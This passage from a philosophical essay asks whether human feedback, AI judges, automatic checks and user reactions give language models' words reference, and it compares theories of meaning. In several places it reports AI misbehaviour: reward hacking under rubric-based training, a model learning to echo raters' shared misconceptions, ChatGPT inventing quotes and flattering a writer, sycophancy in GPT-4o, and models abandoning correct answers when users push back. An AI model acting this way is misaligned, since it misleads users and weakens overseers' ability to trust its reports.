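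Occasional distortion doesn't refute the argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in the 2023 preprint that animals can misrepresent systematically. A prey animal may often react to a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, but its alarm state is still about predators. Raters who are sometimes wrong could likewise give a model states that are about capitals, provided that real capitals explain why those states led to approval.

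Cojocariu presses a different point. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, whereas a language model's history of selection borrows its connection to the world from human raters. But borrowing need not be a problem. Imagine a trainer who teaches a dog to find explosives by hiding samples and giving the dog a treat when it sits beside one. The trainer decides when the dog has succeeded, yet the state that makes it sit is plausibly about explosives. If the trainer instead gave treats whenever the dog sat beside someone the trainer found suspicious, the dog might learn to read the trainer's face. The dog depends on a human in both cases. What differs is whether the treats follow the explosives or the trainer's opinion. (The dog also has a nose, while a text-only model has to rely on what people have written.)

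The frog example makes the objection look stronger than these papers do. We determined what the frog's detector is about by asking what had kept the behaviour going, which was food. For a language model, reward plays that role. Training reinforces false answers that raters believe, but not true answers that they disbelieve. If the raters' beliefs stay fixed, changing the facts doesn't change the reward. By this test, the model's states are about what raters will accept.

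A defender can reply that the same test gives the wrong result for a frog. A frog benefits from a fly only once it has digested it, so if we hold digestion fixed, the fly makes no difference to the benefit. But the cells in the frog's eye are about flies rather than digestion, because they contribute to digestion by responding to flies. The corresponding question for a model is what its states must respond to for the model to get approval, and the answer depends on the kind of mistakes that raters make.

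Suppose raters judge 90% of questions correctly. In one group, the mistakes are random slips that differ from person to person. The model can't predict from a question whether the next rater will slip, so its best policy is to give the true answer every time, which wins approval 90% of the time. In a second group, everyone shares the same misconceptions about 10% of the questions. Giving the true answer still wins approval 90% of the time, but giving the answer the raters believe wins it every time. The model has already learned many common misconceptions from text, so it could well learn to do this.

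In the first group, then, a state that carries information about the facts is the best way to get approval, and the facts explain why training reinforces it. In the second group, the raters' beliefs explain the reinforcement better. Developers could find out which group their own raters resemble by collecting several raters' verdicts on questions with known answers. The majority of three raters will be right 97% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 90% of the time if the mistakes are shared, however many raters the developers add.

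Most real groups presumably make both kinds of mistake, so the argument might work for claims about the capital of France and fail for claims about the memory of goldfish.

A more direct test would give raters a source with a known pattern of errors. Researchers could start with a base model whose internal activity distinguishes capitals from other large cities, and give the raters an atlas that lists the largest city as the capital of every African country but is right about the rest of the world. The raters would trust the atlas and judge the model's answers about half the countries in each continent. Researchers would then ask the trained model about the African countries that no rater had judged. If it names Lagos as the capital of Nigeria when it previously named Abuja, it has learned to follow the atlas. If it still names Abuja, even though the raters favored the largest city for other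 African countries, their errors have not generalized. That would be some evidence that the model had learned to give true answers rather than follow the atlas, although it might merely have memorized the atlas's errors one by one.

Researchers could then apply Williams's method with the atlas as a third structure. They would adjust the model's internal map to fit the real capitals, the patterns of word use, or the atlas, and see which change most increased the reward that the raters would give. They would also need a second group of raters with an accurate atlas, to check that the difference came from the raters' beliefs rather than the extra training.

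These experiments would show which explanation holds for a particular model. Developers can also make truth the better explanation by making verdicts depend more on the facts. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw, a rater who relied on memory would give the same verdict as before, while one who checked an up-to-date source would not. The verdict of the castaway who builds both catapults depends even more on the facts, because it would have been different if the coconut had stayed in the sling.

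When raters can't check an output, it might help to estimate what they believed about it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling an evaluator's beliefs about what an AI system did, to interpret the evaluator's feedback better. If a rater approved of a program because she wrongly thought it had passed all its tests, her approval would no longer count as approval of what the program did. The proposal concerns what people value, and applying it to factual truth would require a good model of where raters go wrong.

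Even if the objection succeeds completely, the model still differs from Harnad's dictionary, which connects words only to other words, because raters' beliefs are not text. A state that training had selected for carrying information about what people believe would refer to something outside language, though not to Warsaw. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for something like this in their blog post, which suggests that a model's content may be partly or wholly "alien" and fail to match human concepts. For example, a state might be about what well-informed people will accept as a country's capital. We have no word for that, and such a state would be very hard to distinguish from one about capitals until people got a capital wrong.

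### A reward model in between

In RLHF, most of the reinforcement comes from a reward model rather than from raters. In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, the reward model scored answers without checking them against any outside source. One might therefore say that training selected the language model's states for earning high scores from another network, which has no more access to Poland than the language model does.

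An extra link doesn't break the causal chain, as the uranium example showed. The reward model learned from people's verdicts how to score answers, so facts that influenced the verdicts can influence the scores. The objection also doesn't apply to DPO, which trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It would be odd if a model's words referred to things when it was trained with DPO but not when RLHF gave it the same probabilities.

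The objection does show that, for most facts, the causal link in the first step of the argument comes from text, while the selection in the third comes from raters' verdicts on other subjects. Suppose no rater ever judged an answer about Mongolia, and the reward model gives a high score to "Ulaanbaatar". Its information about Mongolia must come from text. The raters contributed a more general tendency to prefer true answers to false ones.

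This works only if the reward model learned a general preference for truth. If it learned a shortcut, such as preferring long answers, the shortcut explains the reinforcement. Rescoring the language model's answers with a second reward model trained on different comparisons would help detect this. An answer that scored high because of the first reward model's quirks should lose its advantage under the second, although a shortcut that both had learned would go undetected.

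The frog's case also differs in timing. Each fly that fed an ancestral frog was there at the time, whereas a reward model relies on verdicts collected earlier. If Poland moved its capital, a reward model trained before the move would go on rewarding "Warsaw" thousands of times, until somebody collected new verdicts. Teleosemantics can accommodate this delay because it already explains content by past selection, but the delay makes the language model's states about Poland's capital more likely to be out of date.

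### Reference without feedback

Human feedback may not be necessary for reference. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, yet it developed internal states that tracked the board and affected its predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training selected these states because tracking the board helps to predict the next move. If so, the states have the function of tracking the board, and they acquired it without a human having to judge the moves.

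This limits the argument from feedback without refuting it, since feedback would then be one source of reference among others. The best defence of feedback's importance is that board games are unusual. In Othello, the position determines which moves are legal, so a model that tracks the board correctly will also predict legal moves correctly. On other subjects, a model can predict text correctly and still be wrong about the world, as it would be if Poland moved its capital and the text stayed the same. Feedback could extend reference to the many subjects on which text is incomplete or wrong.

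The line between the two kinds of subject isn't sharp, though. Facts constrain much other text the way they constrain a list of moves, including train timetables, chemical tables and computer programs printed with their output. A base model that tracked the facts behind these texts would predict them better, and by the same argument its states would have the function of tracking those facts. Human feedback would therefore matter least in domains where text is most reliable.

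The preprint's suggestion that a model can acquire a function from examples in a prompt is less convincing. The preprint cites research that likens learning from a prompt to a temporary version of training. But the model's weights don't change, and nothing selects one internal state over another because of how it performed. The examples set a standard for the answer, but it is hard to see what gives any particular state the function of meeting that standard.

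Adding senses or a body doesn't automatically give a model reference either. In the 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings would have far richer data than any language model. But its training would still only reward it for matching recordings, so on their account the extra senses would not by themselves give its states reference. Putting a language model in a robot also isn't enough if nobody trains the model on the results of the robot's actions.

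### Functions from the people who use the model

All these arguments depend on the premise that a state's function comes from its history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that for AI systems it is better to look at what people want from them. (Etiological functions come from a thing's causal history, and metasemantics is the study of what gives something its meaning.) AI systems are artefacts, and the purposes of their designers, deployers and users can give them functions. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering factual questions is one of its "deployment functions", even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

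Engineers don't know what most parts of a neural network do, so they can't have intended those parts to do it. According to the abstract, the parts can still have functions, as the minerals in Roman concrete do. Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because its minerals form plate-like structures and resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. The minerals contribute to that purpose by forming plates, so forming plates is their function. In the same way, an internal state has the function of carrying information about capitals if it helps the model answer people's questions by carrying that information.

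On this account, a state can still misrepresent, because it can fail to contribute what the model's purpose requires. Another advantage, according to the abstract, is that deployment functions fit what interpretability researchers want to know. Someone investigating why a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice cares about what its states contribute to its current job, which may differ from what its training rewarded.

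If this is right, human feedback loses its special role. A base model that someone uses to answer geography questions would have the function of answering them correctly, so its answer "Warsaw" would be a mistake after the move. The approval objection would also be much weaker, because it wouldn't matter that raters had rewarded a popular misconception, so long as people now use the model to find out what is true. Feedback would still make the model better at answering correctly, but the model's function would come from how people use it.

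Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that this gives up on the original problem. Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have meaning that doesn't depend on our interpretations, and a function that depends on our purposes seems to make meaning depend on us in another way. The Roman minerals would have formed plates whatever anyone wanted, but doing so wouldn't have been their *function* if builders hadn't wanted durable harbours. Also, a teacher might ask a model for Poland's capital, while a novelist might ask the same model what an ignorant character would say. If purposes determine content, the same internal state could have different contents for each of them, even if its activity was identical.

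The historical account avoids that result but has another strange consequence. Suppose a computer fault scrambled a file and happened to produce an exact copy of a preference-trained model. The copy would answer every question as the original does, and experiments on its internal states would give the same results. But on a strictly historical view, its states would have no functions and would refer to nothing, because the copy has no history of selection. Someone looking up capitals could rely on the copy as much as on the original, which is a good reason to think that deployment functions are the better guide for most practical purposes. The historical view still fits Harnad's question better, because rewards that depended on the facts during training would remain part of a model's history even if everyone stopped using it.

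## Other theories of meaning and what they say about feedback

Human feedback is central to the teleosemantic argument because it is part of the training history that gives a model's states their functions. It matters less on most other theories of meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. According to Millière and Buckner, both this debate and the kind of evidence that counts in it depend on what people think gives words their meaning. An experiment on RLHF could therefore settle an argument only between people who share a theory of meaning.

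### Reference through a word's history

In the 1970s, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that names refer through chains of speakers. Parents name a baby, other people learn the name from them, and someone far down the chain can use it to refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*

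In an example adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and tells her maths teacher. She had never heard of Peano before, and the one thing she believes about him is false, because Gödel proved it. Her claim is still a false one about Peano rather than a true one about Gödel. If Lucy can refer to Peano with so little knowledge, a model's ignorance of the world need not stop its words from referring either. The octopus on the cable receives only form, but Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the forms in a model's training text have histories of meaningful use, and they think those histories may be enough for the model's words to refer.

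On this theory, a base model's words can refer before anyone has rated its answers. If Poland had just moved its capital to Kraków and a base model still output "Warsaw" as the capital, it would have succeeded at predicting text, but its sentence would be a false one about Warsaw. RLHF might make such sentences rarer, but it would not change which city "Warsaw" names.

The main difficulty is Kripke's further requirement that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't put it into words. They admit that they see no clear argument either way on whether a model can have one.

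Others try to do without the intention. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) argues that a model's design can replace it, because a system built to reproduce the patterns in its training text will go on using names as people have used them. Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement. People sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and Pepp thinks that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a name's reference.

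*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives preference training a larger role. It argues that the chains of human communication don't reach a model's outputs, and that the outputs get their meaning from the designers' intention that the model produce true sentences. Developers who ask raters to reward true answers clearly have this intention, whereas someone who trains a base model may want only plausible text. On this theory, though, meaning comes from the intention, so the ratings would be evidence of it more than a source of meaning themselves.

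A word's history also can't explain how a model refers to something new, a problem that Lederman and Mahowald raised in 2024 and Millière and Buckner describe. For example, a model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and invent new names for its parts. Lederman and Mahowald suggest attributing an intention to the model if that best explains its behaviour. Feedback could strengthen the case for doing so. A base model continues whatever document it receives, so its apparent aims change with the document. A preference-trained chatbot behaves more consistently like someone trying to answer a question, so attributing intentions to it would explain more of what it does, although supervised fine-tuning is partly responsible for this consistency.

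### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes mainly from conceptual role, the relations between one concept and others. They use examples such as "perpetual motion machine", a phrase that has a meaning although no such machine exists. We know that the machine would run for ever without fuel and that physics rules it out. Text contains plenty of evidence about relations between concepts, so a base model could learn a good deal of meaning from it.

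Piantadosi and Hill add that to find out what a model means, we have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, because we can't tell from its architecture, training data or training objective. We therefore can't infer anything about meaning from RLHF alone. Feedback changes what a word means for the model only as far as it changes the relations between those states.

In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) expects preference training to alter a model's concepts very little, because this training aims to control the model's output and does not significantly change its internal representation. The experiments on Llama described earlier partly support this view. Post-training hardly changed the direction for truth, and the large change in the direction for refusal came mostly from supervised fine-tuning. A chatbot may have much the same concept of a capital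 city as its base model but a largely new concept of a request to refuse.

A well-known problem for the theory is that if a concept's meaning depends on all its relations, any change in the network changes every meaning a little. Updating a chatbot to make it more polite would also change what the chatbot means by "coconut". A defender can say that the old and new meanings are similar enough, but must then explain how similar they need to be.

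Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise a different objection, using the word "and". The word should be an easy case, because it doesn't name anything and its role seems to consist of a few rules: from "it is raining" and "it is cold" you may infer "it is raining and it is cold", and from that sentence you may infer either part. But a lamp wired to two switches in series follows the same pattern, since it lights only if both are on, and the lamp doesn't mean "and". They conclude that the pattern amounts to conjunction only if the things it connects already express something true or false.

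A language model's "and" has connections that the lamp lacks, to "or", "but" and thousands of other words, so far fewer things share its whole pattern. More than one thing still might, as in the example of the frog's brain that happens to match a galaxy of asteroids. On a pure conceptual role theory, raters' verdicts can't rule out the wrong interpretations by depending on the facts, because meaning depends only on the resulting relations inside the model, not on what caused them. Someone who thinks the causes matter holds a different theory.

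### What the speaker intends

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models don't have those intentions.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually the kind used in sports. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means that kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call what Sita said false. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners naturally understood it differently.

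They extend the point to words with only one ordinary meaning. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could use the same ones, so an intention has to settle which conventions a speaker is following. A Canadian who says "There is something in the boot" means footwear, while a British speaker may mean the trunk of a car. The speaker's intention need not be conscious. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal that explains why she said "bat".

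Human feedback might matter to the second premise, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that fine-tuning "proceeds in much the same way" as the first stage of training, with people perhaps helping to determine the correct completion. This describes supervised fine-tuning fairly well, but not RLHF, which scores whole answers and has no correct next token. They conclude from their account of training that any beliefs a model has must be about which tokens go together. This inference comes close to Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy, since it moves from how a model learned to what its states are about.

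A correct description of RLHF doesn't show that a model has intentions, but it makes the second premise depend on evidence about what is inside the model. Some of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claims about this are too strong. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true of the initial vector, but later layers adjust it to the context. Schüle gives the example of "play", which a model represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". If one of these adjusted states were a concept of the animal, and explained why the model wrote "bat", it would largely meet Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard for an unconscious intention.

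Another of their arguments is harder to answer. They imagine a language, English\*, that has the same sentences as English but different meanings, and whose speakers happen to write exactly the same texts. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so the weights don't determine what its words mean. Human verdicts might not distinguish the two models either. If "capital" in English\* means largest city and "Canberra" is the name of Sydney, then "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is true in both languages. Raters in both communities would prefer it, and RLHF would leave the models identical. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks meaning lies entirely inside the model. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept the argument's conclusion, because on their theory two identical models can mean different things if their words have different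 histories.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why chatbots' answers seem meaningful and are often useful. They compare an answer to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like a sentence. Readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and they can gain knowledge from this "ersatz" meaning. On this view, RLHF makes the pretence more useful, because the natural reading of an answer is true more often.

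The comparison with the ant works less well after preference training. The ant's trail resembles a sentence by chance, and how anyone would read it had no influence on the ant. A preference-trained model writes "Canberra" partly because raters read such sentences in their ordinary sense and approved of them, so the ordinary meaning of the words partly explains why the model produces them. This doesn't amount to an intention, but it does mean that readers aren't merely pretending the words have a meaning.

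Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise. They think social conventions and the mechanical side of producing language are enough to give a sentence its meaning, and they note that even people sometimes say something other than what they have in mind. On their view, a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a true English sentence whether or not the chatbot means anything by it, and feedback doesn't change that.

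They also argue that familiar complaints about chatbots assume that what chatbots write has meaning. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised work that it had not retrieved, claimed to be reading "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. On their view, we can call this flattery or fabrication only if we take the sentences to mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the sentences could be false on the meaning that readers give them. The example shows that the dispute makes little practical difference, because both sides would tell Guinzburg not to believe the answer.

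One could instead challenge the second premise by arguing that theories of communication require too much of speakers. On Paul Grice's account, a speaker intends to produce a belief in a listener, intends the listener to recognize that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of the reason for the belief. If ordinary talk doesn't require all three intentions, a model's lack of them proves little. This objection works better against Grice than against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who require only that a concept explain the choice of words.

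Preference training may bring a model slightly closer to having intentions. Millière and Buckner report the philosopher Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs for their value in reaching a goal. Some systems fine-tuned on human preferences arguably do this. But a system can aim at approval without intending to tell anyone something, such as that a bat is stuck in the window.

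### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

A sentence can be meaningful without anyone asserting it. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone hasn't made a claim about Chad. Williams and Bayne (2024) give this example in *Chatting with Bots*, where they ask whether chatbots ever make claims.

There is a fair case that chatbots make assertions. People use them because their answers are often informative. Chatbots also seem to switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and we object much less to a falsehood in a story. We expect people who assert something to defend it, give reasons for it and take it back if it turns out to be unsupported, and chatbots do all of this fairly well. However, post-training may have made them worse at judging when to take a statement back. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models gave up their answers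 more often than base models when a user objected without giving a reason. This weakens the case, because a person who withdrew every statement when asked "Are you sure?" would hardly seem to have asserted anything.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people who deal with the system must be able to sanction it. A base model fails the first requirement because its outputs function only as probable text. Fine-tuning for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, so human feedback could help a model meet this requirement if raters reward correct answers and not just agreeable ones.

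The requirement about sanctions has three parts, as Williams and Bayne explain it. People must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can track a chatbot's reliability, and RLHF arguably makes a model sensitive to people's judgments of its credibility. But Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots fail the third part. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but nobody has sanctioned it, because losing credibility isn't bad for a thermometer.

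Penalizing falsehood is therefore not enough to turn a model's outputs into assertions. A score of −3 for a wrong answer changes the model's weights much as the button changes the thermometer's settings. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before anything could be bad for it. Better raters can't give a system either of these. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, similarly holds that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they talk to, and regards this care as a kind of respect.

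Perhaps someone else makes the assertion, with the chatbot as a proxy. If a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, she does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne doubt that this works for chatbots, because in an ordinary conversation with one, nobody obviously fills the father's role. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, agrees that treating chatbots as proxies leaves nobody clearly responsible, and concludes that either these machines don't speak at all or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

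Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots proto-asserters, by analogy with how people develop the capacity to assert. This label fits the effects of feedback better than a yes or no answer to whether chatbots assert, because training for correctness can give a model one part of what assertion requires and still leave it with nothing to lose.

### Text that the makers find appropriate

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, starts from the way philosophers of science think about models such as maps and climate simulations. Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed, rather than the structure of language or, directly, the world. People mostly use the model to generate fictitious examples of that text. On this view, talking to a chatbot is a kind of fiction in which the user's imagination plays a central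 part.

On this view, preference training matters a great deal because raters and their instructions help define which text is appropriate. RLHF changes which text the model represents, but it doesn't make the model represent the world. For example, InstructGPT's answer that nobody can predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin contains little information about cannonballs, but it may be a good sample of the humble tone that OpenAI had encouraged raters to reward.

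But the makers can include truth among their standards for an appropriate answer. If an answer about a capital city is appropriate only when it is true, a model can't represent the appropriate answers well without information about capitals. Then there is little difference between representing the text and representing the world.

Calling some conversations fiction is also strange. Stone and Stojnić mention the columnist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It gave him almost a dozen real options, and he enrolled his children in one. Ruyant accepts that these fictions can have real effects once people adopt them. That doesn't explain why an invented camp would have been a fault in Klein's conversation but not in a short story.

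### Encounters with the world

Cojocariu begins with animals. A cat hunting a mouse follows the mouse's position and speed, and the mouse matters to the cat. The cat has no language, yet its mind is connected to the mouse. A child has the same kind of connection to cats before she learns the word "cat", which then attaches to what she has already experienced. For Cojocariu, grounding is this concerned encounter with the world, and reference comes later, when speakers coordinate their experience with the public use of a word.

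Language models learn only the public use of words. Cojocariu accepts that raters apply standards such as accuracy and have the experience that models lack. But a rater gives the model only a number that makes some texts more probable, so the model doesn't acquire the rater's grounding. Adding a camera wouldn't help, because the model would still have no history of encounters that mattered to it.

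Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model trained on Earth to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "heavy" no longer feels the same and going outside can kill them. The model still generates advice to step outside for fresh air. According to Cojocariu, its associations would begin to change only when the settlers' own writing entered its training data.

That leaves out feedback. The settlers could rate the model's answers, and a settler who gave the advice about fresh air a low rating would correct the model without writing anything about Mars. Her rating would depend on conditions on Mars. She would still be passing on her own experience of the planet, so Cojocariu's main objection still stands, but the model's answers would no longer depend only on text about Earth.

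Two problems with this view are harder to avoid. Cojocariu accepts that no test conducted in language could distinguish a grounded system from one that had merely mastered language, so a chatbot's conversation could never be evidence that it is grounded. It is also unclear how much someone must encounter a thing before their word can refer to it. Nobody has encountered an electron the way a cat encounters a mouse, but physicists refer to electrons. If their encounters with instruments and other objects are enough, a defender of the view has to explain why those encounters allow physicists to refer to electrons, but not a model one step further removed, trained on what physicists write.

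The table compares these views with teleosemantics. Only the row on assertion is about what a speaker does with a sentence.

| View | Does a base model's output have meaning? | Does feedback alter the answer? | What would alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word history | Probably, inherited from human use | No, except perhaps for new names | A break in the chain, as when "Napoleon" becomes an aardvark's name |
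| Conceptual role | Yes, as far as its internal relations match ours | Only by changing those relations | Any training that reorganizes the model's concepts |
| Speakers' intentions | No, readers supply it | Not by itself | Concepts inside the model that explain its choice of words |
| Social convention | Yes | No | Output that follows no language's conventions |
| Teleosemantics (about internal states) | Perhaps, where prediction depends on tracking facts | Yes, if the facts explain why raters approve | Any training that rewards states for tracking the world |
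| Norms of assertion | It may, but the model asserts nothing | Partly, by giving outputs the function of being true | A system for which losing credibility is bad |
| Appropriate text | As a fiction that readers take part in | No, but it changes which text the model represents | People adopting the text as their own |
| Concerned encounter | Only as a pattern of public use | No | A history of encounters that matter to the system |

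## Rewards from AI judges, automatic checks and interaction

On several of these theories, how feedback affects meaning depends on what the feedback responds to. InstructGPT's feedback came from people who compared answers. Current models get much of their reward from other models, programs that check their answers, users, or the results of their own actions, and each of these sources responds to different facts.

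According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the developers used simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, they replaced the usual reward model with the language model itself, which judged answers against written criteria. They say this required only a minimal set of human annotations.

Human comparisons may still be important. Lambert writes that companies often see human data as a major technical advantage, but that their best practices are opaque, so the exact proportions are hard to know.

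### AI judges with written principles

An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's answers. The best-known early version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and still uses for its Claude models. In the first stage, a model criticizes its own answer against a written principle, such as truthfulness, and rewrites it. It repeats this with other principles, and the developers fine-tune the model on the final versions. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. These choices replace the human comparisons in RLHF, which otherwise proceeds as usual.

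According to Lambert, a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten, while an AI judge's costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has a lot of noise and little bias, while AI data has little noise and a lot of bias. (Human bias is low only by comparison, because raters often favour answers that agree with the user.) Averaging many verdicts reduces noise but not bias. For example, language models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, and collecting more verdicts from the same judge won't remove that preference.

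Many judges now work from a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls rubrics and comparisons the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks without an automatic check. Lambert gives an example rubric for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on the mysteries of the ancient world. The answer must contain exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and should convey a sense of intrigue. One of the ten criteria mentions communicating accurately, but none requires the artefacts to exist, so a model could invent all five and still score well.

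*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a gap of this kind. Strong judges that used the rubrics preferred the model's answers after training, while strong judges without rubrics preferred its answers from before this training.

An AI judge that only reads can't add facts that weren't in the human text and judgments that shaped it. Its verdict depends on its weights, the principles and the text in front of it, so all its information about Poland must come from those. In the octopus story, it would be a second octopus on the same cable. Its verdicts can still be useful, because spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding one. They can also lead a model to state what it had already learned from text.

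A judge can be trained on more than what people wrote or thought. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a judge of computer programs by giving it a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the result of the program's tests and −1 when it doesn't, so the judge also learns from what happened when programs ran. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) proposes judges that use tools to gather evidence for their verdicts, much as a second octopus might ask somebody on the beach to try the catapult.

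### Automatic checks

A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares a maths answer with the known solution, runs code against its tests or checks a proof. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that such a program always gives the same answer the same score and costs almost nothing to run. A reward model is an approximation, so a language model can more easily find ways to get high scores for bad answers.

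Automatic checks also allow far more practice than people could mark. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand proofs by mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

The facts an automatic check tests depend on the task. Running a program shows how it behaves without relying on anyone's opinion. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. For a question about a capital city, the check compares the answer with one that a person supplied earlier. That stored answer is also a human judgment, perhaps made more carefully than a rater's, and it can go out of date. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about agents that search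 saved copies of web pages, whose reward can encourage them to retrieve outdated facts with confidence.

Checks make mistakes, though random ones may do surprisingly little harm. Suppose a check gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the answer is right or wrong. If a right verdict on a right answer scores 1, and so does a wrong verdict on a wrong answer, a model that is right with probability p has an average score of

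e + p × (1 − 2e)

If the check is wrong 20% of the time (e = 0.2), raising the model's accuracy from 50% to 90% raises its average score from 0.50 to 0.74. Higher accuracy raises the score as long as the check is right more than half the time. This fits the claim in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards.

Systematic mistakes in the reward are worse than random ones. If the tests never cover a certain case, a program that handles it badly gets the same reward as one that handles it well. After Wen and colleagues trained a model using only two simple tests to determine the reward, people accepted its wrong programs more often.

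Where tests exist, rewards from them seem to train models better than an AI judge does, at least when the judge's criteria are poor. In preliminary experiments on coding agents, *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) found that rubrics from a relatively weak model could not match rewards from tests. But most open-ended requests, such as a request for comfort, can't be checked with tests.

### Reactions of users

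Users react to a chatbot by pressing a thumbs-up button, correcting a sentence, rephrasing the question or giving up. Unlike hired raters, they know what they wanted and may later find out whether the answer worked.

*Echo* (2026) points out that an agent working in the open world has no automatic way to tell whether it did what the user needed, and proposes learning from how users refine its work. A refinement can be more informative than an overall judgment of the work, because if someone changes only the date in a draft email, the date was probably wrong and the rest was acceptable.

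However, users often react before they can check the answer, and someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer. Their rating then measures how good the answer seemed, which is how OpenAI's reward from thumbs-up ratings may have contributed to the flattery in GPT-4o. Users who notice a mistake may not bother to report it.

### Results of actions

An agent that acts in software or in the physical world can also learn from the results of its actions. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models learned two puzzle games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, without being told the rules. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Such a reward can depend on facts that nobody has written down, but a single number for the whole game gives little indication of which move was the mistake.

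Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the robot's bodily states and its movements. They think at least some internal states survive this training because those states help the robot choose actions that have the intended effect on the world. The selection step of their argument is easier to defend here than for RLHF, because a dropped cup is a failure whatever a rater believes.

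But success in training may not carry over to new situations. *ERA* (2025) compared agents trained by reinforcement learning to do simulated household tasks. The agents did about equally well on familiar types of task, but on one unfamiliar type, ERA's agent succeeded 66% of the time and an earlier agent, VAGEN, 28%. ERA's agent had first learned from additional examples and background knowledge, so reinforcement learning was probably not the only reason it did better.

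An agent can learn from the consequences of its actions without a reward. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), agents try actions and learn from the situations that result. This teaches them what an action leads to, but they still depend on human examples to learn whether the result is desirable.

### Two mistakes and who would catch them

Suppose Poland has just moved its capital to Kraków, and a model still says the capital is Warsaw. Suppose the same model writes a hotel billing program that counts the nights in each stay but treats every February as having 28 days. Because 2028 is a leap year, the program will charge a guest who stays from 28 February to 1 March 2028 for one night instead of two.

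| Source of the reward | "Warsaw", just after the move | The hotel program |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | Misses it unless she has heard the news or looks it up | Catches it if she knows programming and thinks of leap years |
| AI judge | Misses it if its training text is older than the move and it can't search | Has a good chance of catching it, because leap years are a well-known source of bugs |
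| Automatic check | Rewards "Warsaw" and penalizes "Kraków" until somebody updates the stored answer | Catches it only if a test includes a stay over 29 February |
| User's reaction | Misses it at first, but the user may complain after travelling to the wrong city | The guest has no reason to complain, though the hotel may notice the missing money |
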